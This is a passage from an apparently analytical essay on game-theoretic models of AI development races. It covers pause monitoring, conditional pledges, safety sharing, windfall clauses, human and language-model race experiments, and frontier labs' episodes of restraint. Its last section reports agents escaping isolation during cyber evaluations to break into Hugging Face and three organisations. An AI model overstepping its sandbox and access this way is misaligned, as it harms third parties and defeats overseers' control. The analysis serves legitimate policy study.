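*Agreements Have a Clock* applies this logic to two governments that agree to pause. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other discovers the breach in time and both race. The other government must then have at least a 32 percent chance of finding out in time. If inspectors would uncover a breach at a rate of $m$ per month and the other government has $w$ months to respond, this chance is

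$$1-e^{-mw}.$$

With 12 months to respond, $m$ has to be about 0.032, so inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breach. Detection at that rate is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

Better monitoring costs more, and neither government will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's numbers, they can afford enough monitoring only if they have at least 6.9 months to respond to cheating. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a government that cheats later can advance faster, which leaves the other less time to respond. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below the 6.9-month minimum and the agreement stops being sustainable,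 although the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

The date depends on the terms of the agreement.

| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| none | 18.9 |
| monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| the leader needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
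| computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. The more alike the rivals are, the shorter the pause they can sustain. If the two countries are equal and a six-month lead is decisive, no agreement can start. If a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, an agreement can last 12.4 months.

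Gan also considers the case where governments think a race would carry the same 80 percent risk as in the simulations. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart after a breach, so its threat to restart isn't believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. A developer with a strong safety preference can also lack a believable threat, although its promise to pace is easier to believe.

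The payoffs are illustrative and describe governments, but in any such game the required rate of discovery is inversely proportional to the response time. If a company's rivals had one month to respond instead of 12, inspectors would have to find breaches 12 times as fast. In Gan's game, monitoring at that rate would be worthwhile only if its cost fell to about a seventh of the baseline. Companies may be able to achieve that if evaluators already work inside their buildings, but not if inspectors have to search a country for hidden data centres.

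### Promises when leads are short

A developer with a lead of a few weeks can lose it by keeping almost any serious promise. Critics can therefore argue that such a developer will promise only what it would have done anyway, or will drop the promise as soon as a rival catches up. In the signalling example, a reckless developer would make such pledges as often as a cautious one.

A promise of restraint is easier to keep if it applies only while rivals also hold back. Suppose a cautious A has the payoffs of the assurance game and makes an unconditional pledge, and breaking it would lower A's payoff by 1.5. If B paces too, A gets 4. If B races, A gets 0 by keeping the pledge and 0.5 by breaking it, but would have gotten 2 if it had never pledged. The pledge is worth making only if A thinks B is at least 43 percent likely to follow. If the pledge lapses when B races, A gets 2 in that case and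 loses nothing by offering it, however unlikely B is to follow.

The case for a conditional pledge assumes that developer A can see what its rival B is doing and respond at once. If A takes three months to notice that B is racing, the pledge holds A back for those three months anyway. Inspection is therefore more valuable when A's lead is short, because A could lose the whole lead before learning that it was free to race.

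A reckless developer loses nothing by making a conditional promise if it expects the condition never to be met, so its rivals learn little from the offer. The condition is also less likely to be met the more rivals it covers, and it can become a loophole. For instance, OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival depended on somebody deciding which projects qualified.

For these reasons, a conditional promise has to rely more on binding than on signalling. Two developers could each place a deposit with a third party, and either would forfeit its deposit if evaluators found that it had raced while the other slowed down. Even a developer with a short lead can start by letting evaluators in before any slowdown. This slows it only a little, and its rivals can then check whether it keeps the conditional promises it makes later.

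## Can a cautious developer change the race by sharing its research or its gains?

A developer with a lead of a few weeks can't offer its rivals much restraint, but it can share its research or its gains without slowing down. Giving away a safety method may make caution easier for everyone, and committing to share the profits of winning makes losing less bad.

### Sharing safety methods

People who wear seat belts or bicycle helmets may take more risks because they feel protected, but the extra risk usually offsets only part of the protection. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors to explain why the offset could be larger in AI development. Each company in the model trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given strength less dangerous, so a company can either keep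 its plans and face less risk or build a stronger system at the old risk. Competition pushes companies towards the stronger system, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

The offset stops once companies reach a level of performance they can't afford to exceed, and any further safety improvement then lowers the risk. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, concludes that safety research may help most when companies are not safety-conscious, because those companies are already near that limit. More careful companies still have room to speed up, which may cancel out small improvements. Safety improvements can even raise the risk, as in Stafford and colleagues' example of states that had been holding back their most capable technology, but Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice.

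The size of the offset also depends on the kind of method, as we can see by adding safety research to the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues. Without any new method, two teams that know nothing about capabilities each choose a safety level of 0.5 when $\mu=1$ and enmity is 1.

Suppose a method adds a fixed amount $b$ to the safety of any system without slowing anyone down. If a team's own precautions are $x$, the balance between the gain and the cost of cutting them is

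$$x+b=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

The right side is still 0.5. If $b$ is 0.2, each team cuts its own precautions from 0.5 to 0.3 and the risk stays at 50 percent. The risk falls only when $b$ is above 0.5, because the teams then have no precautions left to cut. A method worth 0.6 would lower the risk to 40 percent.

Now suppose a method halves the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. Cutting safety then gains a team half as much speed as before, so each team chooses twice as much safety and the risk falls to zero.

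The two kinds of method also differ in whether a developer should share them.

| Method | Risk if nobody has it | Risk if only A has it | Risk if both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2 to any system's safety | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| Halves the speed lost to safety | 50% | 25% | 0% |

If A keeps the fixed protection to itself, it has a head start and uses part of it for safety. If A publishes the method, B catches up and both cut their precautions. So a cautious developer should publish methods that make extra care easier, but may do better to keep to itself a method that gives every developer the same protection regardless of its precautions. A filter that any company can attach to a finished model is closer to the fixed kind, and a faster way of testing models is closer to the kind that makes extra care easier. Most methods probably have some of both effects.

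### How much of the benefit racing labs give back

The offset is partial in Gan's model, where the racing labs can't change how much they spend on safety but can speed up. The table shows what happens if safety research becomes more productive at all three labs, for example because one lab publishes better methods.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept their speed | Research share they choose | Resulting risk | Risk under a common rule |
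|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

The labs speed up, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. They have less reason to wait because a month of delay is worth only as much as the danger it removes. More productive safety research removes a larger share of the remaining danger each month, but it also leaves less danger to remove.

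The remaining benefit is large compared with what one lab can achieve by slowing down. In the same scenario, a lab that almost stops its capability research lowers the risk to 57 percent but gives up nearly all chance of winning the prize. A lab whose published methods made everyone's safety research 50 percent more productive would lower the risk to 59 percent and could stay in the race. It is unclear whether any lab could discover methods that good.

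Requiring labs to use more of their computing power for safety has a similar effect. If every lab has to use 25 percent, the risk falls only to about 54 percent, partly because the labs put the rest into capability research and leave none for customers.

### Publishing capability findings

In Gan's model, sharing capability research can stop the race if every lab publishes all its findings at once, so that all of them work from the same frontier.

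If all three labs publish their findings, none can get ahead, so speed no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Publication also leads each lab to weigh danger against delay as the whole industry would. In the ordinary race, a lab that does more research brings its own arrival forward by the full amount but adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add by doing the same. When findings are shared, its extra research moves the common frontier only a third as far, so the time it saves is also a third of what all three would save together.

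The labs therefore slow down as much as they would under a common rule, and the risk falls to 6 percent. If the labs stopped competing for the prize but each kept its own frontier, the risk would be 12 percent.

Gan lists three reasons why real publication falls short of this.

- Labs publish with a delay, which gives them a head start in the meantime. With Gan's numbers, a lab six months ahead of two level rivals would win the prize 44 percent of the time instead of 33.
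- Labs can keep some research secret, and that research gives them a private reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too. Gan's model leaves this out, and limiting publication to domestic labs would require some way of keeping foreign labs from getting access.

The 2013 model gives the opposite result to Gan's. Teams with equal and public capabilities have no lead to give up for safety, so their safety level is zero. Gan's model avoids this by assuming that each lab's safety spending is fixed and that all labs arrive at the same time. Real labs with identical findings could still compete by testing less before release.

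A cautious lab also can't get Gan's result by publishing alone. Its rivals would add its findings to their own and keep competing with each other, now with better technology. Capability findings are therefore more useful to trade than to publish.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a trade between two states in which the leader shares older discoveries and the laggard stops its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

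In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has some chance of yielding transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser. Until then, a state gets the full benefit of a discovery only it knows, and the two states split the benefit of a discovery they both know.

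Under the pact, the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between the states stays constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard does any research, both return to the race. The leader does not slow down, and it is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets technology without doing its own research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting and the laggard receives only technology that the leader has already tested.

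Whether the deal holds depends on the gap. In one example, a state's loss per period from losing the race is four times what it spends per period on research.

| Leader's advantage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 discovery | The laggard prefers to race, because it has a good chance of overtaking |
| 2 discoveries | The deal holds |
| 3 or more discoveries | The leader stops sharing, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat |

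If the harm from losing only equals the cost of research, no gap leads both developers to accept the deal. The laggard would accept it however far behind it is, but the leader has less to fear from a race and prefers to keep its discoveries. When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a large gap is enough to avoid a race, since a distant laggard may give up even without a deal. When they are very valuable, a race is unavoidable at any gap.

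A stronger safety preference can widen the range of leads over which the leader keeps sharing its discoveries. A leader that stops sharing gains exclusive use of a discovery, but the laggard then resumes research and risks accidents that harm the leader too. Stafford and Trager find that if accidents are harmful enough, the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it is. They assume that accidents harm both states equally, but the leader's reason to share comes from its own loss. A leader that minded accidents more than its rival did could therefore be trusted to keep sharing with a lead at which an ordinary leader would stop.

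The leader could also pay the laggard not to race. But a laggard that does no research falls further behind, and eventually the leader can stop paying without any risk of being overtaken. The laggard foresees this and races while it still can, so the leader may never start paying. Sharing knowledge instead keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. Payments do work in some cases where sharing knowledge fails, so neither is always better.

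The deal does not always need inspectors. A laggard that could do research in secret may choose not to when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely, because it gets the leader's older discoveries anyway. If the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, the leader can hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. That arrangement can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader with nothing new to hand over from one that is cheating.

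Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. It is unclear how much of this restraint the trade explains, because countries had other reasons to hold back, such as the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Some studies find that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

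Companies fit the model less well than states. Frontier developers are often close together, and in the example a laggard just behind the leader prefers to race. A company also usually loses less than a state by coming second, and the leader refused the deal when the stakes were low. With several laggards, the leader would need a deal with each, and courts might treat such deals as collusion.

Stafford and Trager suggest another way an actor that cares about everyone's safety could use its knowledge. It can't easily threaten to race recklessly, but it could offer to help whichever competitor is safest. The offer alone might deter the others from cutting corners, so the actor might never have to provide the help. Stafford and Trager leave this idea for future work. The offer resembles OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a safety-conscious rival.

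### Sharing the winnings

A developer can also reduce its rivals' loss from coming second. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI developers commit to donating much of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this pledge to the 2013 model.

Let $\tau$ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let $e_w$ measure how much firms mind the money going to those causes, from 0 (as good as keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The winner's prize is now worth $1-\tau e_w$ instead of 1, and a loser gets something from the donation whoever wins. If every firm signs, their choices are the same as in a race with the lower enmity

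$$\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_w}\,e.$$

Suppose two firms with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize and $e_w$ is 0.4. Their enmity falls to 0.625. If $\mu$ is 1 and they know nothing about capabilities, each raises its safety level from 0.5 to 0.8, so the risk falls from 50 to 20 percent. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44 even though the winner gives half the prize away.

If everyone pledges the whole prize, nobody gains by winning and every firm is completely safe. Each firm then gets $1-e_w$ whoever wins, so it gains by signing if that is more than it would expect to get without the clause. In the paper's main example, with two firms, $\mu=2$, an enmity of 0.5 and public capabilities, firms gain from a full pledge if $e_w$ is at most about 0.4. With five firms the limit rises to about 0.67, because the race without a clause is more dangerous and each firm is less likely to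 win it. So with five firms, they would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than give the money away.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a firm risks nothing by signing first, but any one firm can block it. The paper doesn't examine a pledge by one firm alone, which a cautious developer could make without waiting for others. We can work out the effect of such a pledge from the same payoffs.

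If only A pledges half its prize, B gets 0.3 instead of nothing when A wins, so B's enmity falls from 1 to 0.7. A's enmity stays at 1 because A still gets nothing if B wins. The table shows the results for two firms with $\mu=1$, unknown capabilities and $e_w=0.4$.

| Who pledges | Share of the prize | Risk of disaster | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | – | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
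| A | half | 38% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| A | all | 22% | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| both | half | 20% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| both | all | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Pledging leaves A slightly better off, even when it pledges the whole prize. Losing is less bad for B, so B takes more care. A then wins more often and can take more care too. But B gets almost as much when only A pledges the whole prize as when both do, so B has little reason to make the same pledge.

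A pledge can also help a leader in a race where everyone can see the capabilities. The rival's enmity limits how safe the leader can be in such a race. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3. If the leader pledges the whole prize, the rival's enmity falls to 0.4 and the leader can raise its safety to 0.75 without being overtaken. The risk falls from 70 to 25 percent, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.45.

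These results depend on B valuing the causes A chooses. If B thinks the donations are as bad as a disaster, the pledge changes nothing for B. A developer that wants to calm its rivals should therefore let them help choose the causes. The model also assumes that a company can divide and give away the whole prize. A rival that races because it wants to control the technology, or fears what the winner would do with it, would be harder to reassure with money.

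### Will the winner pay?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* argues that an early pledge is credible because firms rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. In a close race, the leader has a strong reason to stay because the clause lets it take fewer risks. But a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause gains nothing from it and would rather keep the prize. In the paper's two-firm example, the leader is that far ahead in 56 percent of races.

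A company is more tempted to break a promise to share its gains after it has won the race. By then it has already benefited from its rivals' caution, and O'Keefe and colleagues worried that it might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Patell and Guest describe this power shift problem for states. A company could reduce the problem by transferring shares to an independent foundation before anyone wins, so that the foundation would own part of the prize from the start. That would cost the company more today than a promise about profits it may never earn, but rivals could check that the transfer had happened.

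## How do people and language models behave in AI race experiments?

Race models assume that developers work out their best responses. Researchers have tested what people and language models choose in a simple race game. Each player sees what its rival did in the last round and can respond, so the results are relevant to the effect of one developer's caution.

### The game and its thresholds

Two players each run a company and choose a safe or unsafe move every round. Neither sees the other's choice until both have moved. The table gives a player's earnings and progress for one round.

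| Player's move | Earnings if the rival is safe | Earnings if the rival is unsafe | Steps forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knows which round is the last. The player who has gone further wins a prize of 100, and tied players split it. The winner may then have a setback and lose all its earnings. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk, known in advance, times the share of rounds in which the winner was unsafe. If the maximum is 60 percent, a winner who was unsafe half the time loses everything in 30 percent of cases. The loser keeps its small earnings and has no risk of a setback.

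In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han use this game with maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent. Their formulas give these expected payoffs for players who never change their move.

| Player and rival | Payoff at 10% | Payoff at 60% | Payoff at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
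| unsafe against safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| both unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

If the maximum risk is below 0.515, only unsafe play is stable, although two safe players would do better than two unsafe ones at any maximum risk above 0.132. Between 0.515 and 0.921, each player does best by matching the other, as in an assurance game, so safe and unsafe play are both stable. Above 0.921, only safe play is stable.

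The confidence a player needs in its rival's safety also falls sharply as the maximum risk rises from 51.5 to 92.1 percent. Based on the payoffs in the table, a player facing a maximum risk of 60 percent should be safe only if it is at least 68 percent confident that its rival will be safe. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, it needs only 3 percent confidence.

Always playing safe is no longer an equilibrium when players can react to each other. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can make one unsafe move, play safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race at a maximum risk of 90 percent, this player has a 10 percent chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 from staying safe.

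Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. When the risk of disaster is 10 or 60 percent, the equilibrium strategies are always playing unsafe and starting unsafe then copying. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium strategy is starting safe then copying. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player using this strategy falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. Over nine rounds that player earns 16.6, while the winning rival expects 11.8. Losing protects the player from disaster here, but it would not if a disaster hit both companies.

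### What people did

Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 of them finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Participants received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. The prize was worth £2, and an unsafe move earned about 3 pence more than a safe one in the same round.

Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they played unsafe. The data support neither. From the second round on, people played unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and the groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations. Domingos and Han later added a 10 percent condition, where people played unsafe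 64 percent of the time. That is about a third of a standard deviation above the other two, and the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

If people had followed the model's calculation, they would have acted much more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, because they would have needed much less trust in their rivals. Either they did not reason this way or they expected almost all their rivals to be unsafe.

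### Copying the rival

Most clearly, people tended to do what their opponent had just done. In a regression on 2,888 decisions, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent's unsafe move as after a safe one. Given how often people were unsafe overall, that means they made an unsafe move roughly 67 percent of the time after an unsafe move and 46 percent after a safe one.

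This was an exploratory result, and its size depends on the method. Some pairs may be more reckless than others, which would make two players' moves match even if neither copied the other. The type of regression that Domingos and Han preregistered accounts for such differences. For a player whose own last move was safe, it estimates that the odds increase by about a third, which narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). The comparable estimate without that adjustment is about 90 percent. Domingos and Han also warn against reading their estimates as causal, because each player's moves depend on the whole history of the race.

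The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players were safe, each step of lead lowers a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect is reversed, with players further ahead more likely to be unsafe again. One reason may be that players who are often unsafe also tend to be ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of their position from the habits that led to it.

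### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

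For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also report rates at each maximum risk, based on only 20 players per cell. The table shows them next to the rates for people from the second round on.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
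| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply to risk. It chose the unsafe option in almost every decision at 10 percent risk and in almost none at 90 percent. Two players get a higher payoff if both choose unsafe at 10 percent risk and if both choose safe at 90 percent.

GPT-5.4-nano has nearly the same average as people but plays differently. Pham and colleagues sorted people's races into four groups by style, such as starting cautiously or starting aggressively and reciprocating. People appeared in all four groups, with half of them in the largest. 99 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into the cautious group, while almost none of the Gemini models' races did. GPT-5.4-nano was the only model to appear in all four groups, but in different proportions from people.

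The language models also differed in what predicted their moves. In a statistical model that used five facts about the race, the opponent's last move carried 51 percent of the weight for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4 percent for GPT-5-nano, whose moves depended more on the gap between the players. For people it carried 48 percent, though the statistical model predicted their choices only slightly better than chance.

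Every model played against itself, so the study doesn't show how a reckless model would respond to a cautious one.

### More companies, and doubts about understanding

GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time in races with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew. Pham and colleagues don't treat this as a clean test of the effect of more competitors, since adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

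GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it was unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that those leading companies were ahead because they had often been unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano's play hardly depended on its position in the race.

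The description of the executive works as an instruction to the model. Moving from the most risk-averse description to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People bring their own attitudes to the game, and their choices between gambles had almost no relation to how they played (a correlation of −0.015).

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the main seven. It recalled the rules 97 percent of the time, but could update the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and calculate an expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. Its behaviour also changed with the story around the game. When the story was about technology companies, the model was never unsafe at any risk level, but in other stories with identical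 payoffs it was unsafe up to a third of the time.

### Strategies that spread by imitation

The game comes from evolutionary game theory, in which players don't calculate an equilibrium. They play a strategy, compare their earnings with someone else's, and sometimes switch. In *To regulate or not*, Han and three co-authors assume that a player earning $f_A$ copies a player earning $f_B$ with probability

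$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly earnings guide imitation. When $\beta$ is 0.1, a player who earns 10 less than another copies the other's strategy 73 percent of the time. Players also occasionally try strategies at random, so no strategy disappears permanently.

In this version, the race ends when somebody completes a fixed number of steps, and unsafe players move $s$ times as fast. Let $p$ be the chance that a player who is always unsafe suffers a setback. If the race is short, the prize outweighs everything earned along the way. Measured per round, with the prize per round for a safe winner set to 1, two safe players get ½ each and two unsafe players get $s(1-p)/2$ each. An unsafe player gets $s(1-p)$ against a safe one, who gets nothing. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe ones if

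$$p>1-\frac1s.$$

Imitation favours safety only under a stricter condition. In a large population, safe play spreads more easily than unsafe play if it earns more against an even mix of the two. That requires ½ to be larger than $s(1-p)+s(1-p)/2$, or

$$p>1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

With $s=1.5$, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, imitation makes the population unsafe even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because a single unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones.

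Players who start safe and then copy their rival do not lower the upper threshold, because by the time they respond, the unsafe player has a lead they never close. Copying helps only in a very long race, where earnings from each round matter more than the prize. In such a race, with the laboratory game's round payoffs and nobody exposing unsafe players, imitation favours unconditional safety when $p$ is above 0.64 and copiers when $p$ is above 0.25. The laboratory race is closer to a short race, since the prize is worth about 11 per round and the players share only 4 per round.

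Han and colleagues also model a setback that harms the safe rival. This doesn't change either threshold for short races, because a safe player who has lost the prize has almost nothing left to lose.

The evolutionary model fits people's behaviour only loosely. With strong imitation, it predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels, whereas people played unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. Domingos and Han lower $\beta$, the strength of imitation, to 0.01 to match these rates. A player who earns 50 less than another then copies the other only 62 percent of the time, not much more than the 50 percent expected by chance. The fit is therefore weak evidence about whether people follow these strategies.

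### One safe player in a network

In the basic model, every player can meet and copy every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues put the players on networks, where each player races against and copies only its neighbours. On a regular grid, the results barely change. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, unsafe play becomes much rarer in the range where imitation would otherwise produce it. Hubs take part in more races and so earn more in total. Dividing each player's earnings by its number of neighbours brings the results almost back to those for the grid.

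When some players are made permanently safe, starting with the best-connected ones, the effect depends on the length of the race. In long races, one such player in the largest hub, a thousandth of the population, is usually enough to make everyone safe. In short races, safe hubs also reduce unsafe play sharply, but only if there are enough of them. Extra funding or faster development doesn't make up for having too few.

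This result is encouraging for a cautious developer that others look up to, and it resembles Amodei's hope that companies will imitate a careful competitor that succeeds. But the few frontier developers mostly compete with one another, so they look more like the fully connected population than a network of hubs. The result may better describe smaller companies that copy a leading one. In long races with a low risk of setbacks, a single safe hub also suppresses unsafe play even where all the players would have earned more by playing unsafely.

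### A lone cautious player against someone who reciprocates

Domingos and Han let both players in each pair choose freely in the laboratory, so they did not test what happens when one player is committed to safety. We can roughly estimate the effect by assuming that people respond to their opponent's last move and using the larger estimate of that response. A player who is always safe would then face a rival who is unsafe about 46 percent of the time, instead of the average of 58 percent. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, the rival's chance of a setback if it won would fall from 35 to 28 percent. If an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by only a third, the rival would still be unsafe about 54 percent of the time.

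The cautious player would almost certainly lose, because the rival needs only one unsafe move to get ahead for good. With a 46 percent chance of an unsafe move each round, the rival would make at least one in more than 99 percent of nine-round races. The cautious player would earn about 7 units (15 pence), whereas two players who both stayed safe would expect 59 units each. Reciprocity therefore makes the rival somewhat more careful, but not enough to protect the player who chose safety first. People might respond more strongly to a rival who had promised to stay safe, but the participants could not communicate.

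### Small stakes and invented risks

In a race of average length, a participant could expect to lose at most about £2.40, which they had held for a few minutes. Multiplying every payoff by a million would not change the model's thresholds, but it might change how people behave. Raising only the prize, from 100 to 1,000, would make unsafe play stable up to a maximum risk of 0.99 instead of 0.92.

Participants also saw their exact risk in every round. Real developers don't know theirs and disagree about it, so a cautious developer may face a rival that sees no danger, a situation the experiment didn't include.

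Finally, a setback in the game harms only the winner, so the experiment measures how people handle risks to themselves under competition. It can't show how much speed someone would give up to prevent a disaster that a rival might cause, or whether a rival would take more care after seeing them slow down.

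## What has happened when frontier developers restrained themselves?

Frontier developers have published safety policies, withheld models, paused training and let in outside evaluators, all with far more at stake than the players in the experiments. After each episode, rivals could match the restraint, partly match it or carry on as before. Their actions don't show their reasons, because the companies answer to the same governments, hire from the same pool of researchers and have had similar accidents. Two of them can therefore slow down in the same month without either reacting to the other.

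### Safety policies spread, then loosened

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, listed the safeguards needed at each level, and committed Anthropic to pause if its models reached a level before those safeguards were in place. OpenAI published a comparable policy, the Preparedness Framework, that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in early 2025.

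Rivals therefore matched the form of Anthropic's policy, as Amodei's Race to the Top would predict. But governments were also pushing for such policies. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised to write such policies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Adopting a policy was also cheap, because the expensive safeguards applied only to models more capable than those of 2023.

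In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change, and would make one only if that did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The provision makes safety a strategic complement as a matter of company policy, since less caution from a rival permits less from OpenAI. But it does not call for OpenAI to become more careful when a rival does.

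Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's main argument followed the logic of a race model: if a careful developer stopped while others went on with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It also argued that no company could meet the strictest requirements without industry-wide coordination, so it separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry.

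In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, and Anthropic's new condition comes close to making that result a rule. We can't learn from the episode how rivals would have reacted to a pause, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to keep it. We also can't conclude that OpenAI's provision of ten months earlier influenced Anthropic, since both companies were in a close race and had the same reason to want a way out.

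### Withheld models and the summer pauses

A developer gives up more by holding back a finished model than by publishing a policy. In October 2026, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes the remark. If he is right, Anthropic's rivals kept advancing during the delay. But the estimate comes from the company that held back the model, and outsiders can't easily check it.

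In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A month later, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

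This could look like a joint slowdown. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the industry in mid-August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the companies had no formal agreement and that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their release.

The pauses overlapped, but each company paused after its own systems had failed, which is enough to explain both pauses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, two firms may slow down without either following the other if both come to see the danger as greater. The pauses were also short. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

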